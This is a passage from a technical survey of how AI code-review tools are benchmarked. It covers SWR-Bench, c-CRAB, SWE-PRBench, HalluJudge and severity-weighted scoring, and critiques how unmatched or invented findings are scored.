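*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of matching to 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Zeng and colleagues started with every pull request that had review comments and removed those with more than ten commits or a rewritten history, which left 21,350. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each pull request's discussion and commit messages in order and listed the *change-actions*, each consisting of where a problem is, what is wrong and what to do about it. The model did this three times, and Zeng and colleagues kept only the pull requests for which the three lists were consistent. This removes unreliable entries, but it also removes pull requests whose discussions are hard to interpret, so matching is probably easier on this benchmark than on everyday reviews.

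The remaining pull requests fell into two groups, those with at least one change-action and those with none. Zeng and colleagues used SZZ, an algorithm that traces a bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug, to help remove pull requests with problems that the reviewers had missed. They also chose clean pull requests that were similar in size to the others, so that a model could not guess from the length of a change whether it needed comments.

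Five graduate students then checked a sample of 2,000 pull requests, with two students on each, and dropped those whose only issues concerned formatting or documentation. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.66 before they discussed their disagreements, so people often disagreed about whether the change-actions were right, even with these already written out. The final benchmark has 500 pull requests with about 950 issues in total, and 500 clean ones.

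Gemini 2.5 Flash grades a review by splitting it into findings and deciding, for each entry in the key, whether at least one finding identifies it. Each identified entry is a true positive, and each finding that identifies no entry is a false positive. Two findings that identify the same entry therefore count as one true positive, and neither is a false positive. The definitions also allow one vague finding to get credit for several entries.

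Zeng and colleagues compared the judge with three human experts on 100 reviews. The kappa for whether an entry had been hit was between 0.71 and 0.87 for every pair of graders, human or model, which they summarize as about 90% agreement. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a majority vote of three runs barely helped. Grading a full set of reviews cost $1.57.

The AI reviewers scored badly. The best, PR-Review, sends the whole change to a model in a single, carefully structured prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it had a precision of 17%, a recall of 23% and an F1 of 19.4%. With GPT-5 its recall rose to 36% and its F1 to 20.9%. The reviewers that explored the code as agents or used several agents did worse, and adding the output of static analysers to the prompt produced the lowest scores. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how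 current ones would do.

Much of the low precision comes from the clean pull requests, where every finding counts as false. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PR-Review posted about 1.3 findings per pull request, both on the clean ones and on the 500 with issues. The published figures imply that about a third of its findings on those 500 matched. Without the clean pull requests, its precision would have been roughly twice as high.

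Recall fell from 38% on pull requests with one issue to 9% on those with five or more. PR-Review's small number of findings explains most of the drop more simply than Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that tools struggle with complex changes. Pull requests with five or more issues had nearly eight on average, but PR-Review posted only about 1.5 findings on each, so its recall could hardly have exceeded 20% even if every finding had been right.

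PR-Review's average F1 was 26% for logic errors but no more than 16% for any type of maintainability issue. That may be partly because maintainability is a matter of taste, so whether a finding matches depends on who reviewed the change.

To find out what was behind the false positives, three of the researchers read 100 of them, all about how the code behaves:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Ignored the surrounding code | 48% |
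| Treated a large change as a risk in itself | 17% |
| Too vague to act on | 16% |
| Didn't know the project's conventions | 13% |
| Objected to a deliberate exception to good practice | 3% |
| Other | 3% |

In Astropy, an astronomy library, the tool warned that unpacking a variable could cause an error if it had the wrong type, but the same commit had created the variable with the right type. In SymPy, an algebra library, the tool objected to the expression `is S.true`, which is the project's standard way to avoid an error. None of the named causes covers a correct finding that the human reviewers missed.

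### Merging several reviews

When Zeng and colleagues had one model review the benchmark five times, only 27 issues appeared in all five runs. So they tried generating several reviews of each change and prompting a model to merge them into one, keeping the valid points and dropping the mistakes.

Merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised F1 from 15.3% to 21.9%. The paper's headline gain of 43.67% is the relative increase, and the absolute increase is less than seven percentage points. Recall rose from 14% to 30%, while precision, calculated from F1 and recall, stayed at about 17%. The merged reviews therefore found more real issues but also contained many more false positives, in about the same proportion as before.

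Most of the benefit of merging came from the first few reviews. Five merged reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 20.5%, slightly above a single review by the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost about a third less. Merging five reviews by Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the best result in the study, 23.8%.

Kumar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their own test, where pooling the findings of two models lowered F1. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 29% alone and 23% when they added Claude Sonnet 4.6's findings. Adding findings can't lower recall if the original findings and the matching rule stay the same. Precision also rose, from 49% to 63%, although a second model's findings should mostly add false positives. The most likely explanation is that the single and pooled scores came from different matching rules.

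### Why a yes-or-no question works better

An LLM judge can match findings with a key, or it can read a review and score its overall quality. Zheng and colleagues compared the two approaches when they built MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 review tasks. Each task comes from a pull request that went through at least two rounds of comments and revisions. The model is given the current changes and the discussion so far, and has to report the defects and label each as new, still open, resolved or reopened.

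They took a random 10% of the generated comments and had four senior developers record which of the known defects the comments had identified. Then they measured how well each automatic method agreed with the developers, using *quadratic weighted kappa*. This version of kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of cases in which one grader gave the score i and the other gave j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance.

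| Method | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality score | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Yes or no for each defect | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The weakest yes-or-no judge agreed with the developers more than the strongest quality judge did. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the developers had recorded which defects each comment identified, and the yes-or-no judge had to decide the same thing. The quality judge scored usefulness, relevance and clarity, so its scores could have been accurate and still disagreed with the developers' records.

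In a fairer test, Zeng and colleagues showed three experts 1,000 pairs of reviews, each pair about the same pull request, and asked which review was better. An automatic method that chose the review with more hits and fewer false positives had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.62 with the experts, about the same as the experts had with each other (0.56 to 0.63). A judge that scored each review from 1 to 10 had a kappa of only 0.31 to 0.45. BLEU was worse than chance, at around −0.4, because it gave high scores to short, chatty comments that sounded like the human ones but often didn't identify a problem.

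*CR-Bench-v2*, in which each of 174 pull requests has one known bug, provides similar evidence. Three judge models graded the same comments by GPT-5-mini. They credited it with finding the known bug in 21%, 23% and 26% of the pull requests, but rated 75%, 37% and 96% of its comments as useful. The prompt defined a useful comment loosely and told the judge to reserve the label "noise" for comments that were really "annoying or not helpful", and the three models evidently applied that standard very differently.

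Asking a judge whether a finding matches a known bug probably works better than asking it to score the review from 1 to 10, because the narrower question requires less judgment. To score a review, the judge has to decide how to weigh clarity against accuracy and what separates a 6 from a 7, and a confident style may affect the score. It also has to work out whether the bugs in the review are real. A judge with an answer key already has a description of the bug and only needs to recognize it in different words. However, this method only checks for bugs that are in the key.

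Good matching doesn't make scores from different benchmarks comparable. The best model on MCR-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 55%, more than twice the best result on SWR-Bench. But models on MCR-Bench can read the earlier discussion, in which human reviewers have already described some of the defects. Models also sometimes reported a defect that the code's author had already fixed, an error that can't occur in a single round of review. Such a finding could describe the right problem in the right place and still be out of date.

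### Replacing the judge with tests

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues object that an LLM judge's verdict can change with the prompt or from one run to the next. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, replaces the judge with tests, short programs that other code either passes or fails. Each human comment becomes a test that the code should pass only after someone has fixed the problem it describes. An AI reviewer gets credit if a coding agent that acts on its review produces code that passes the test.

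One example comes from python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chatbots. A new function checked whether a keyboard layout was valid, but it looked inside the first row before checking that the row was a list. The human reviewer pointed out that the input `[1]` would cause an error. The test calls the function with `[1]` and expects `False`. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, described the same problem in different words. The coding agent fixed the function based on that comment, and the test passed.

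Most review comments don't survive the conversion:

| Step | Pull requests | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Collect comments from an existing dataset | 671 | 1,313 |
| Keep those that raise a specific issue a test could check | 410 | 595 |
| Write a test that fails before the author's fix and passes after it | 339 | 481 |
| Keep those where a coding agent passes the test by following the human comment | 184 | 234 |

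GPT-5.2 filtered the comments and wrote the tests, with up to three attempts for each. The coding agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it never saw the tests. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues added the last step so that a failure would indicate a problem with the review rather than with the agent. Because of this step, the human comments pass 100% of the tests by construction, so that figure doesn't measure how good human reviewers are.

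In the evaluation, each AI reviewer comments on the 184 pull requests, the same coding agent revises the code based on those comments, and the tests run on the revised code. The overall score is the share of the 234 tests that pass.

| AI reviewer | Comments per pull request | 42 behavioural tests | 192 structural tests | All 234 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
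| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Together, the four passed 97 of the tests (41.5%), counting every test that at least one of them passed. They did relatively well on correctness and robustness but badly on documentation and design, which often depend on a project's conventions.

The main objection to c-CRAB is that only its 42 behavioural tests run the code under review and check the result. The other 192 tests (82%) are structural, meaning they search the source text for particular patterns or check which functions and parameters exist. The test for the PostHog comment, for instance, looks for `TextField` in the source code. This applies the same-fix criterion in its strictest form, since any other solution fails, however good it is.

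Claude Code's overall lead also comes entirely from the structural tests. On the behavioural tests, Claude Code, PR-Agent and Codex each passed 16 of 42. Claude Code posted four times as many comments as Codex, which gave the coding agent more chances to make the change a test requires, and c-CRAB has no penalty for comments that don't lead to a passed test.

Even a behavioural test can be written so that only one fix passes. A test for the double refund might use a fake gateway that processes the first refund, reports a timeout, and counts the requests it receives. If the author's fix was to remove the retry, the test might pass only when the count is exactly one. A finding that recommended an idempotency key would then fail, because the corrected code still sends a second request and relies on the gateway to ignore it. Two of the researchers checked 50 of c-CRAB's tests against the original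 comments and agreed with each other on 84% of them. They attributed the disagreements to tests that covered only part of a comment or were tied too closely to one implementation.

The coding agent can also make the grading less reliable. Given only the finding "check the error handling around the gateway", a capable agent might discover and fix the double payment by itself, and the vague finding would get full credit. The agent can also misunderstand a good comment. And although the tests are repeatable, the agent's code varies from run to run, so c-CRAB doesn't eliminate the randomness that its creators dislike in LLM judges.

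Low pass rates don't necessarily mean the reviews were bad. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues had two people examine all 92 comments the four AI reviewers made on six of the pull requests, and the two examiners judged 77 useful. The AI reviewers mostly raised different concerns from the human reviewers, with more comments about testing and unusual inputs and fewer about design, documentation and maintainability.

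## Findings that no human raised: valid extras and invented issues

A finding that matches nothing in the answer key may be a real bug, a trivial remark or an invented issue. Every benchmark needs a rule for scoring such findings, and the choice of rule can change a tool's measured precision severalfold.

### Scoring an unmatched finding

Suppose human reviewers raised 4 issues on a set of pull requests. An AI reviewer posts 10 findings, and 2 of them match the human comments. Of the other 8, 5 describe real bugs and 3 describe problems that don't exist.

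| Rule for unmatched findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as false | 2/10 = 20% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Ignore them | Not measured | 2/4 = 50% |
| Verify each one | 7/10 = 70% | 2/4 = 50%, or 7/9 = 78% with the real extras added to the key |

Adding the 5 real extras to the key brings the number of known issues to 9. The reviewer found 7 of them (78%), but that rate is inflated because 5 of the 9 came from the reviewer itself.

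Counting every unmatched finding as false requires no further judgment. Qodo uses this rule, and so does *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which tests reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 machine-written texts, including Python functions and tutorials. But the rule can't distinguish a reviewer that finds valid extra issues from one that invents them. In the example, precision is 20% whether the 8 unmatched findings are valid or invented.

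Ignoring unmatched findings avoids that unfairness. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) takes this approach to reviews of agent instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. It covers three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 446 pull requests. Two people judged whether each AI review covered each human concern, and they had to quote the passage that raised it. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an AI reviewer could replace a human one, but a tool could post hundreds of wild guesses without lowering its score.

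Verifying every finding is the fairest rule, but it takes the most work. Anthropic spent six months scanning important software projects for security holes and found over 29,000 candidates. People had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Benchmark builders have the same problem on a smaller scale, so they either check a sample by hand or use an LLM judge.

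### How often the extras are real

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, checked a sample by hand. They started with 739 human comments on 240 pull requests from Java and Python projects. They discarded comments that were unclear or recommended no improvement, which left 447 comments on 179 pull requests. They then gave ChatGPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, each file a human had commented on, along with its diff, and asked it to list any issues.

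ChatGPT made the same recommendation as the human reviewer in 45 of the 447 cases (10%). In another 58, it found the same type of issue in the same place but was vague or proposed a different fix. Counting these raises its recall to 23%.

It also made 1,189 comments that didn't match any human comment, even partially. Crupi and colleagues examined 292 of them:

| Verdict | Comments |
|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 |
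| Not meaningful | 68 |
| Generic | 86 |
| Needed too much knowledge of the project to judge | 23 |

The researchers found 39% of the sampled comments meaningful, or 43% of those they felt able to judge. If the sample is representative, ChatGPT made about 470 meaningful comments that no human had made, slightly more than the 447 human comments in the key. Its precision would be 8% if every unmatched comment counted as false, and about 44% if the meaningful ones counted as correct.

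One of the extras was a plain bug in Certbot, a program that renews security certificates for websites. The new code shortened two lists of domain names if they were too long, one for successful renewals and one for failures. The part that handled failures contained this:

```python
if len(failed_domains_str) > 16_000:
    ...
    renewed_domains_str = failed_domains_str[:16_000]
```

The last line stores the result under the wrong name, so it overwrites the list of renewed domains with the failed ones and doesn't shorten the list of failures. ChatGPT pointed out this error, which the human reviewers had missed.

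The generic comments are harder to classify. Some asked the author to double-check the change, and a few only summarized it. Crupi and colleagues planned to sort all comments into meaningful and not meaningful, but gave up after 30 because so many were neither wrong nor useful. A grader that checks only whether a comment is true would give these full credit. A comment counted as "meaningful" if developers should at least consider it, which is a fairly low bar, and the researchers making that judgment didn't work on the projects.

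The number of extras also depends on how carefully people reviewed the code. In *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 82% of an AI reviewer's findings were new on pull requests with three or fewer human comments. Where people had left ten or more, 52% of its findings overlapped with theirs. If every unmatched finding counted as false, the same tool would have a precision of roughly 18% on the lightly reviewed code and 52% on the rest. Much of that difference would come from the human reviewers. (The study also reports no "author-identified" false positives at all, which is hard to believe given what others have found.)

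More recent models can find bugs that are much harder to spot than Certbot's. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports in *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) that prompting an LLM uncovered serious vulnerabilities that the company's existing tools and manual reviews had missed. WorkOS investigated each one and fixed the problems.

But a bug can be real without being worth anyone's time. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, testing researcher Keles (2026) reports filing over 500 bug reports in a month. Verification would count every one of them as correct, though Keles wonders whether bugs that billions of people have never run into were important.

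### SWE-PRBench

SWE-PRBench is designed to treat unmatched findings more fairly. Kumar, its author, collected about 3,000 recent pull requests and kept 350, mostly in Python, each with at least two substantive human comments. He excluded pull requests on which AI tools had written more than 30% of the comments, so that the answer key would reflect human judgment.

A judge, GPT-5.2, gives each AI comment one of three labels:

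- **Confirmed:** a human raised the same underlying issue in the same area, and both comments would lead to the same kind of change.
- **Plausible:** the comment is correct about the code shown and raises a reasonable concern, but no human raised it.
- **Fabricated:** the comment makes a false claim, describes a bug that doesn't exist, or refers to code that the model wasn't shown.

The score for a pull request is

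s = 0.40r + 0.25p + 0.15a + 0.10q + 0.05e − 0.25h − 0.15ρ − 0.10φ

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. Here r is recall, p is precision, a is how close the matched comments are in meaning, q is how easy the comments are to act on, and e is the share of comments that are confirmed. The penalties are for the fabricated share (h), for repetition (ρ), and for having more than 70% plausible comments (φ).

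In the example with 10 findings, the 5 real extras would count as plausible and incur no penalty. If the judge misclassified them as fabrications, h would rise from 0.3 to 0.8 and the penalty would lower the score by another 0.125, nearly as much as the best models scored in total.

Kumar tested eight models on a sample of 100 pull requests. The table gives the share of issues raised by human reviewers that each model found when given only the diff and a short summary, and the model's average rate of fabricated comments over three settings with different amounts of context. The last two columns give its score in the settings with the least and most context.

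| Model | Human issues found | Fabricated comments | Score, diff only | Score, most context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 32% | 0.181 | 0.118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 35% | 0.172 | 0.126 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 31% | 35% | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 23% | 0.190 | 0.122 |
| Mistral Small | 26% | 25% | 0.131 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 42% | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 19% | 0.134 | 0.090 |
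| GPT-4o-mini | 21% | 35% | 0.110 | 0.093 |

The abstract gives the range of issues found as 15–31%, but the detailed results run from 21% to 31%. Models that found about the same number of issues could differ a lot in how much they invented. For example, Sonnet 4.6 found nearly as many issues as DeepSeek V3 but had a clearly lower rate of fabrication. Human reviewers seem to invent far less. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* checked 1,987 substantive review comments for its answer key and removed only 25 (1.3%) as false.

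The fabrication rates are probably overstated, though. Kumar's program gave the models at most four changed files per pull request, while the median pull request in the dataset changed six. A correct remark about a file the program left out would count as fabricated. The omission probably lowers recall too, since some human comments must have concerned code that the models weren't given.

### Does more context help?

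All eight models scored lower with the most context than with the diff alone. Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 on issues that depend on surrounding code in the same file, which the extra context was supposed to help with. Both Mistral models improved slightly between the second setting and the third, although Kumar writes that every model got worse at each step. Kumar attributes the lower scores to models having trouble focusing on the changed lines when other code surrounds them.

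Crupi and colleagues got a similar result. When they gave ChatGPT all the changed files and as many imported files as would fit, the share of human comments it matched fell from 10% to 4%. It also found nothing to criticize in 56% of the pull requests, up from 4%, and a smaller share of its extra comments was meaningful.

We can't infer much about current AI reviewers from either experiment. ChatGPT-4 Turbo is very old, and Kumar's largest context setting was only about 2,500 tokens, or a few pages of text. In both experiments, a program chose the context in advance. An agent can identify a possible issue first, then look up the code that would confirm it or rule it out. The database company Materialize uses agents this way. Its *Finding Bugs using LLMs* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6 but raised fewer false alarms. The newer model read more of the code to check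 that something could trigger the bug. The comparison was limited and informal, but it fits what Trębacz and colleagues found when they gave a reviewer access to the whole codebase.

Models that find more real bugs can still invent others. Anthropic reports that models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic benchmark to over 85% in less than two years, and that open-source maintainers now receive high-quality reports where they used to get mostly slop. But Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites independent researchers who found that models able to detect nearly every real bug also reported plausible vulnerabilities in code that developers had already fixed.

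### Kinds of invented issue

Invented issues are wrong in different ways, and each kind needs a different check. The examples here are all false findings about the refund change. In these examples, the shop's other code checks who owns an order before calling the refund function, and the shop's policy allows partial refunds.

| Kind of invention | False finding | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't exist | "The new `max_retries` setting has no upper limit." | A search, which finds no such setting |
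| A guard overlooked elsewhere | "A customer could refund someone else's order." | The ownership check in the calling code |
| A misread requirement | "This should reject partial refunds." | The shop's refund policy |
| An impossible input | "This crashes if `amount` is a word." | The calling code, which always passes a number |

References to nonexistent code are the easiest to catch, because a search or a compiler can often find them. In an example from Crupi and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote that a new `@Transactional` label in ThingsBoard, a platform for connected devices, might be redundant because another function, `doSaveDevice`, already had one, but `doSaveDevice` had no such label.

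To find an overlooked guard, the grader has to trace how data reaches the suspicious line, because the guard may be in the calling function, another file or a library. ChatGPT could even miss structure in the code it was shown. It warned that two new log messages in the Ray project might produce duplicates, but they were in different branches of the same condition, so only one could appear.

Impossible inputs are a common problem in property-based testing, where a tester states a general rule and a program tests it on many random inputs. The tester must also specify which inputs are allowed. Anthropic built an agent that works out the rules from the code's type annotations, function names and comments. If such an agent assumes too wide a range of inputs, it will report failures that can't happen in practice. The remedy is to start from an action a user or another program can take and check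 whether the bad value reaches the function.

Misread requirements are the hardest to settle because the code may not contain the answer. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which five reviewers judged reported mismatches between a system's documents and its code. The majority called 15 genuine and 7 false, and 2 were tied. The reviewers were unanimous on only six of the 18 that all five felt able to decide. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.13, barely better than chance. For claims of this type, the measured precision may depend on who verifies the findings.

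### Checking a comment against the diff

Atlassian, a workplace software company, has an AI reviewer that posts over 40,000 comments a month. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM judge could detect which comments like these are invented, without an answer key.

Their definition treats a comment as a set of claims c₁, …, cₙ. For each claim, G(cᵢ) = 1 if the diff fully supports it and G(cᵢ) = 0 otherwise. The comment is a hallucination if G(cᵢ) = 0 for any claim. In practice, the judge reads the diff and the comment and gives a score from 0 (every claim supported) to 4 (completely unsupported or contradicted).

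Tantithamthavorn and colleagues tried four prompts on 143 comments from Atlassian's reviewer. Two researchers had labelled each comment by hand, with a third to break ties, and 32 (22%) were hallucinations.

| Prompt | What the judge does | F1, Gemini 3 | F1, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Scores the comment straight away | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Few-shot | Sees five scored examples first | 0.79 | 0.67 |
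| Multi-step | Traces each claim to the diff, then looks for conflicts | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Tree of thoughts | Looks for evidence that the comment is sound and that it isn't, then weighs the two | 0.85 | 0.76 |

With Gemini 3, the direct prompt cost about $0.009 per comment and the tree-of-thoughts prompt about $0.014, so checking every comment is affordable.

In one case that the judge got right, the AI reviewer suggested calling `isPresent()` on the value of a request header. Only the `Optional` type has that method. The diff called `length()` on the same value, and `Optional` has no `length()` method, so the suggestion couldn't work. The AI reviewer probably made this mistake because the surrounding function returns an `Optional`.

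The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. The best judge had a precision, recall and F1 of 0.85 each, but its recall on the 32 hallucinated comments alone can't be 85%, because catching 27 of them gives 84% and catching 28 gives 88%. The published figures are probably averages across two classes, sound comments and hallucinated ones. If the averages are weighted by the number of comments in each class, recall is the share of all comments that the judge labelled correctly, and a judge that approved every comment would get 78%.

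Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared the judge with the reactions of Atlassian's developers, who had given 557 comments a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Of the comments that Gemini 3 approved with the direct prompt, 69% had a thumbs up, but so did 66% of all the comments, so the judge's approval barely predicts whether developers will like a comment. From the published figures, it approved 65% of the comments that developers liked and about 58% of those they disliked. Developers can dislike a comment that is true, so this is a poor test of whether the judge detects invented issues, but it suggests that filtering comments this way would remove many good ones.

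### What the judge can't see

A judge that sees only the diff can accept invented issues and reject valid ones. Suppose a finding on the refund change reads, "Two employees could refund the same order at once, because nothing locks it," but the calling code locks the order first. The issue is invented, but the judge can't see the calling code. It may well accept the finding, which is fluent and specific, because the diff contains no lock.

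The same judge could reject the duplicate-refund finding even though it is true. Nothing in the diff shows how the payment company treats a repeated request, so the claim is unsupported under a strict reading of HalluJudge's definition. One of the study's examples has a similar problem. A change made the program look up a user in the background instead of waiting for the result, and the AI reviewer warned that an attacker could insert commands into a database query. The researchers called this a hallucination because the diff contains no query. The lack of a query shows that the change didn't introduce the vulnerability, but the function that looks up the user is outside the diff and might already have had it.

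Giving the judge the whole codebase solves only part of this, because it can still misread the code. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a function that converts colours between formats. A guard checks that the input has the expected colour model, which normally ensures that it also has the right number of channels. But the guard has a special branch for a wildcard colour model that approves the input without comparing anything, so an attacker can use it to get a malicious file past the check. An LLM that reads the function accepts the guard as sufficient and labels the code secure. A judge that missed the branch would label a correct report of this bug as invented.

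### Proof by running the code

If a finding predicts that the program will do something wrong, the grader can run the program and see. The unpaid-refund finding claims that the code records a refund even if all three attempts time out. To test this, the grader writes a fake gateway that always times out and tries to refund 50 on an order with no earlier refunds:

```python
gateway = AlwaysTimesOut()
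try:
    refund(order, 50)
except TimeoutError:
    pass
assert order.refunded == 0
```

The last line checks the rule that an order shouldn't show a refund nobody received. The new version breaks this rule because `order.refunded` is now 50. The old version stops with a timeout error and leaves the value at 0, so the test passes. Running both versions therefore shows that the pull request introduced a real bug. The same fake gateway receives exactly three requests, which refutes the claim that the loop might retry forever.

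Failing to reproduce a bug is weaker evidence than reproducing it, because the grader may have set up the wrong conditions, or the bug may appear only when two operations happen to overlap. Tests usually can't check findings about naming or design.

Many bugs also give no obvious sign of failure. Testers call a crash an *oracle*, a signal that identifies a failure without any knowledge of what the program is for. The refund function finishes normally but saves a false record. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies such bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. It compares four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Whichever method finds a logic bug, someone still has to work out the implicit rule before a test can confirm that the code breaks it. If they get the rule wrong, the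 test will seem to confirm a bug that doesn't exist.

Formal proofs have the same weakness, because a proof applies only to the model of the software someone wrote and the specification they chose, and either can be mistaken. But Tolmach and Klaus (2026) think translating software into a language for machine-checked proofs is an excellent way to find bugs. In *The proof is in the spec*, they discuss a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 did this for a software kit, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed real bugs.

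The duplicate-refund finding is false if the real payment company recognizes repeated refunds without an idempotency key, because the customer then gets paid only once. A fake gateway that treats every request as new will pay the customer twice, which seems to confirm the bug. No test with a fake gateway can settle whether the bug is real, so the grader would have to read the payment company's documentation or try the real service.

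## Severity labels and weighted scores

A plain count of correct findings doesn't reflect how much each one matters. Severity labels sort issues by how much harm they would do if the code were merged, so a benchmark can give more credit for a serious bug than for a trivial one. But someone has to assign the labels, often without knowing how people use the software.

### Why equal counting rewards trivia

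Suppose an answer key lists one critical payment bug and nine complaints about names and code comments. Reviewer A reports only the payment bug, and Reviewer B reports only the nine complaints. Both have perfect precision, but A has 10% recall and B has 90%.

Answer keys built from human comments tend to contain far more trivial problems than critical ones. In the review tasks that Zheng and colleagues sorted, people had raised about 24 trivial problems for every critical one. A company can therefore raise its tool's score more easily by making the tool pickier than by making it better at finding hard bugs. People who review with AI may also become pickier without finding more serious bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers with AI help reported more low-severity issues but no additional high-severity ones.

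The usual remedy is to give each issue a weight that depends on its severity:

weighted recall = total weight of the issues found / total weight of the issues in the key

weighted precision = total weight of the correct findings / total weight of all findings

Weighted F1 is the harmonic mean of weighted precision and weighted recall. If a critical issue has a weight of 4 and a low one has a weight of 0.5, the key in the example has a total weight of 4 + 9 × 0.5 = 8.5. A's recall rises to 4/8.5, or 47%, and B's falls to 4.5/8.5, or 53%. That closes most of the gap, but B is still ahead because eight low issues count as much as one critical issue at these weights.

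### Severity schemes in use

Many tools use four tiers from low to critical. CodeAnt AI, which sells a code reviewer, defines a critical issue as one that can cause data loss, security vulnerabilities or system failures. A high issue affects functionality or reliability, a medium one affects code quality or maintainability, and a low one is a matter of style. Even with written definitions, some findings could fit more than one tier. The unpaid-refund finding is that the code can record a refund nobody received. That could be critical, since it corrupts the shop's data, or high, since it's a feature that works incorrectly. If critical issues have a weight of 4 and high ones have a weight of 2, labeling the bug critical instead of high doubles its effect on the score.

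Anthropic's reviewer has three labels. "Important" means a bug that the author should fix before merging, "Nit" means a minor issue that needn't delay the merge, and "Pre-existing" means a bug that was already in the codebase. The last label describes a bug's origin rather than its severity. For example, the refund function's old failure to check the amount would be "Pre-existing" regardless of how much money it had cost the shop.

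Priority codes indicate how soon a team should act. P0 usually means "drop everything else", and higher numbers mean the problem can wait. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex posts only P0 and P1 issues on GitHub, so priority also determines whether the author sees a finding. Teams can change what the codes mean. One of OpenAI's sample instructions has Codex treat typos in documentation as P1 so that it reports them, and another makes typos P0. Under the P0 instruction, a benchmark weighted by priority code would count a typo as much as a duplicate refund.

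Security researchers can sometimes measure harm directly. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each model can cause. The scale has five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next. A model reaches a tier only by producing the crash, so nobody has to guess the bug's severity. Few review findings can be tested this way. Most bugs in a refund function, for example, don't crash anything.

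### Production bug or credible risk

Another way to draw the line is to ask what the evidence shows. A *production bug* will cause wrong behaviour in the running software under conditions that occur. A *credible risk* has a plausible path to harm, but nobody has shown that the harm occurs. Three tests separate them:

- **A reachable trigger.** The finding names an input, a state or a sequence of events that real use can produce. For a security bug, it's enough that an attacker can produce it.
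- **A stated consequence.** The finding says what goes wrong and for whom. "This is fragile" doesn't pass.
- **Evidence for both.** A test, a traced path through the code, a log or a document shows that the trigger can occur and that the consequence follows.

A production bug has a plausible trigger, a consequence that matters, and complete evidence for both. A credible risk has a plausible trigger and a stated consequence, but the evidence for at least one of them is incomplete. A finding is neither if it has no plausible trigger or no consequence that matters, or if the evidence refutes it.

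Here are four findings on the refund change, assuming that the shop's staff get an alert whenever the refund function stops with an error:

| Finding | Trigger | Consequence | Evidence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If all three attempts time out, the code still records the refund." | The gateway is down | The order shows a refund the customer never got | A test with a fake gateway | Production bug |
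| "Staff no longer get an alert when a refund fails." | The gateway is down | Nobody notices that the customer is waiting | The same test and the alert's settings | Production bug |
| "Retrying can issue duplicate refunds." | The gateway pays but answers too late | The shop pays twice | Nothing yet on how the payment company treats repeats | Credible risk |
| "The log says 'retrying' after the last attempt." | The gateway is down | One misleading line in a log | The code | Neither |

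The human reviewer raised only one problem, the duplicate refund, and it is a credible but unconfirmed risk until someone checks how the payment company treats repeated requests. A grader should therefore record the evidence with the label so that someone can revise the label later.

This split measures certainty more than harm. A bug that pays customers twice could cost the shop far more than a missing alert, even though the alert is in the higher tier. A benchmark meant to measure both should label them separately. The evidence test also favours reviewers that can run code and works against bugs that are difficult to reproduce. Discarding every credible risk would remove some of the most serious bugs from the key.

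### DashBench

DoorDash used severity weights in DashBench, a benchmark it published in July 2026 to compare versions of its own code reviewer. In that reviewer, a scout model first reads the change and flags suspicious areas, then another model investigates the strongest leads and drops those that turn out to be unfounded. DoorDash can swap either model while keeping the benchmark cases fixed, and it also tests single models without a scout.

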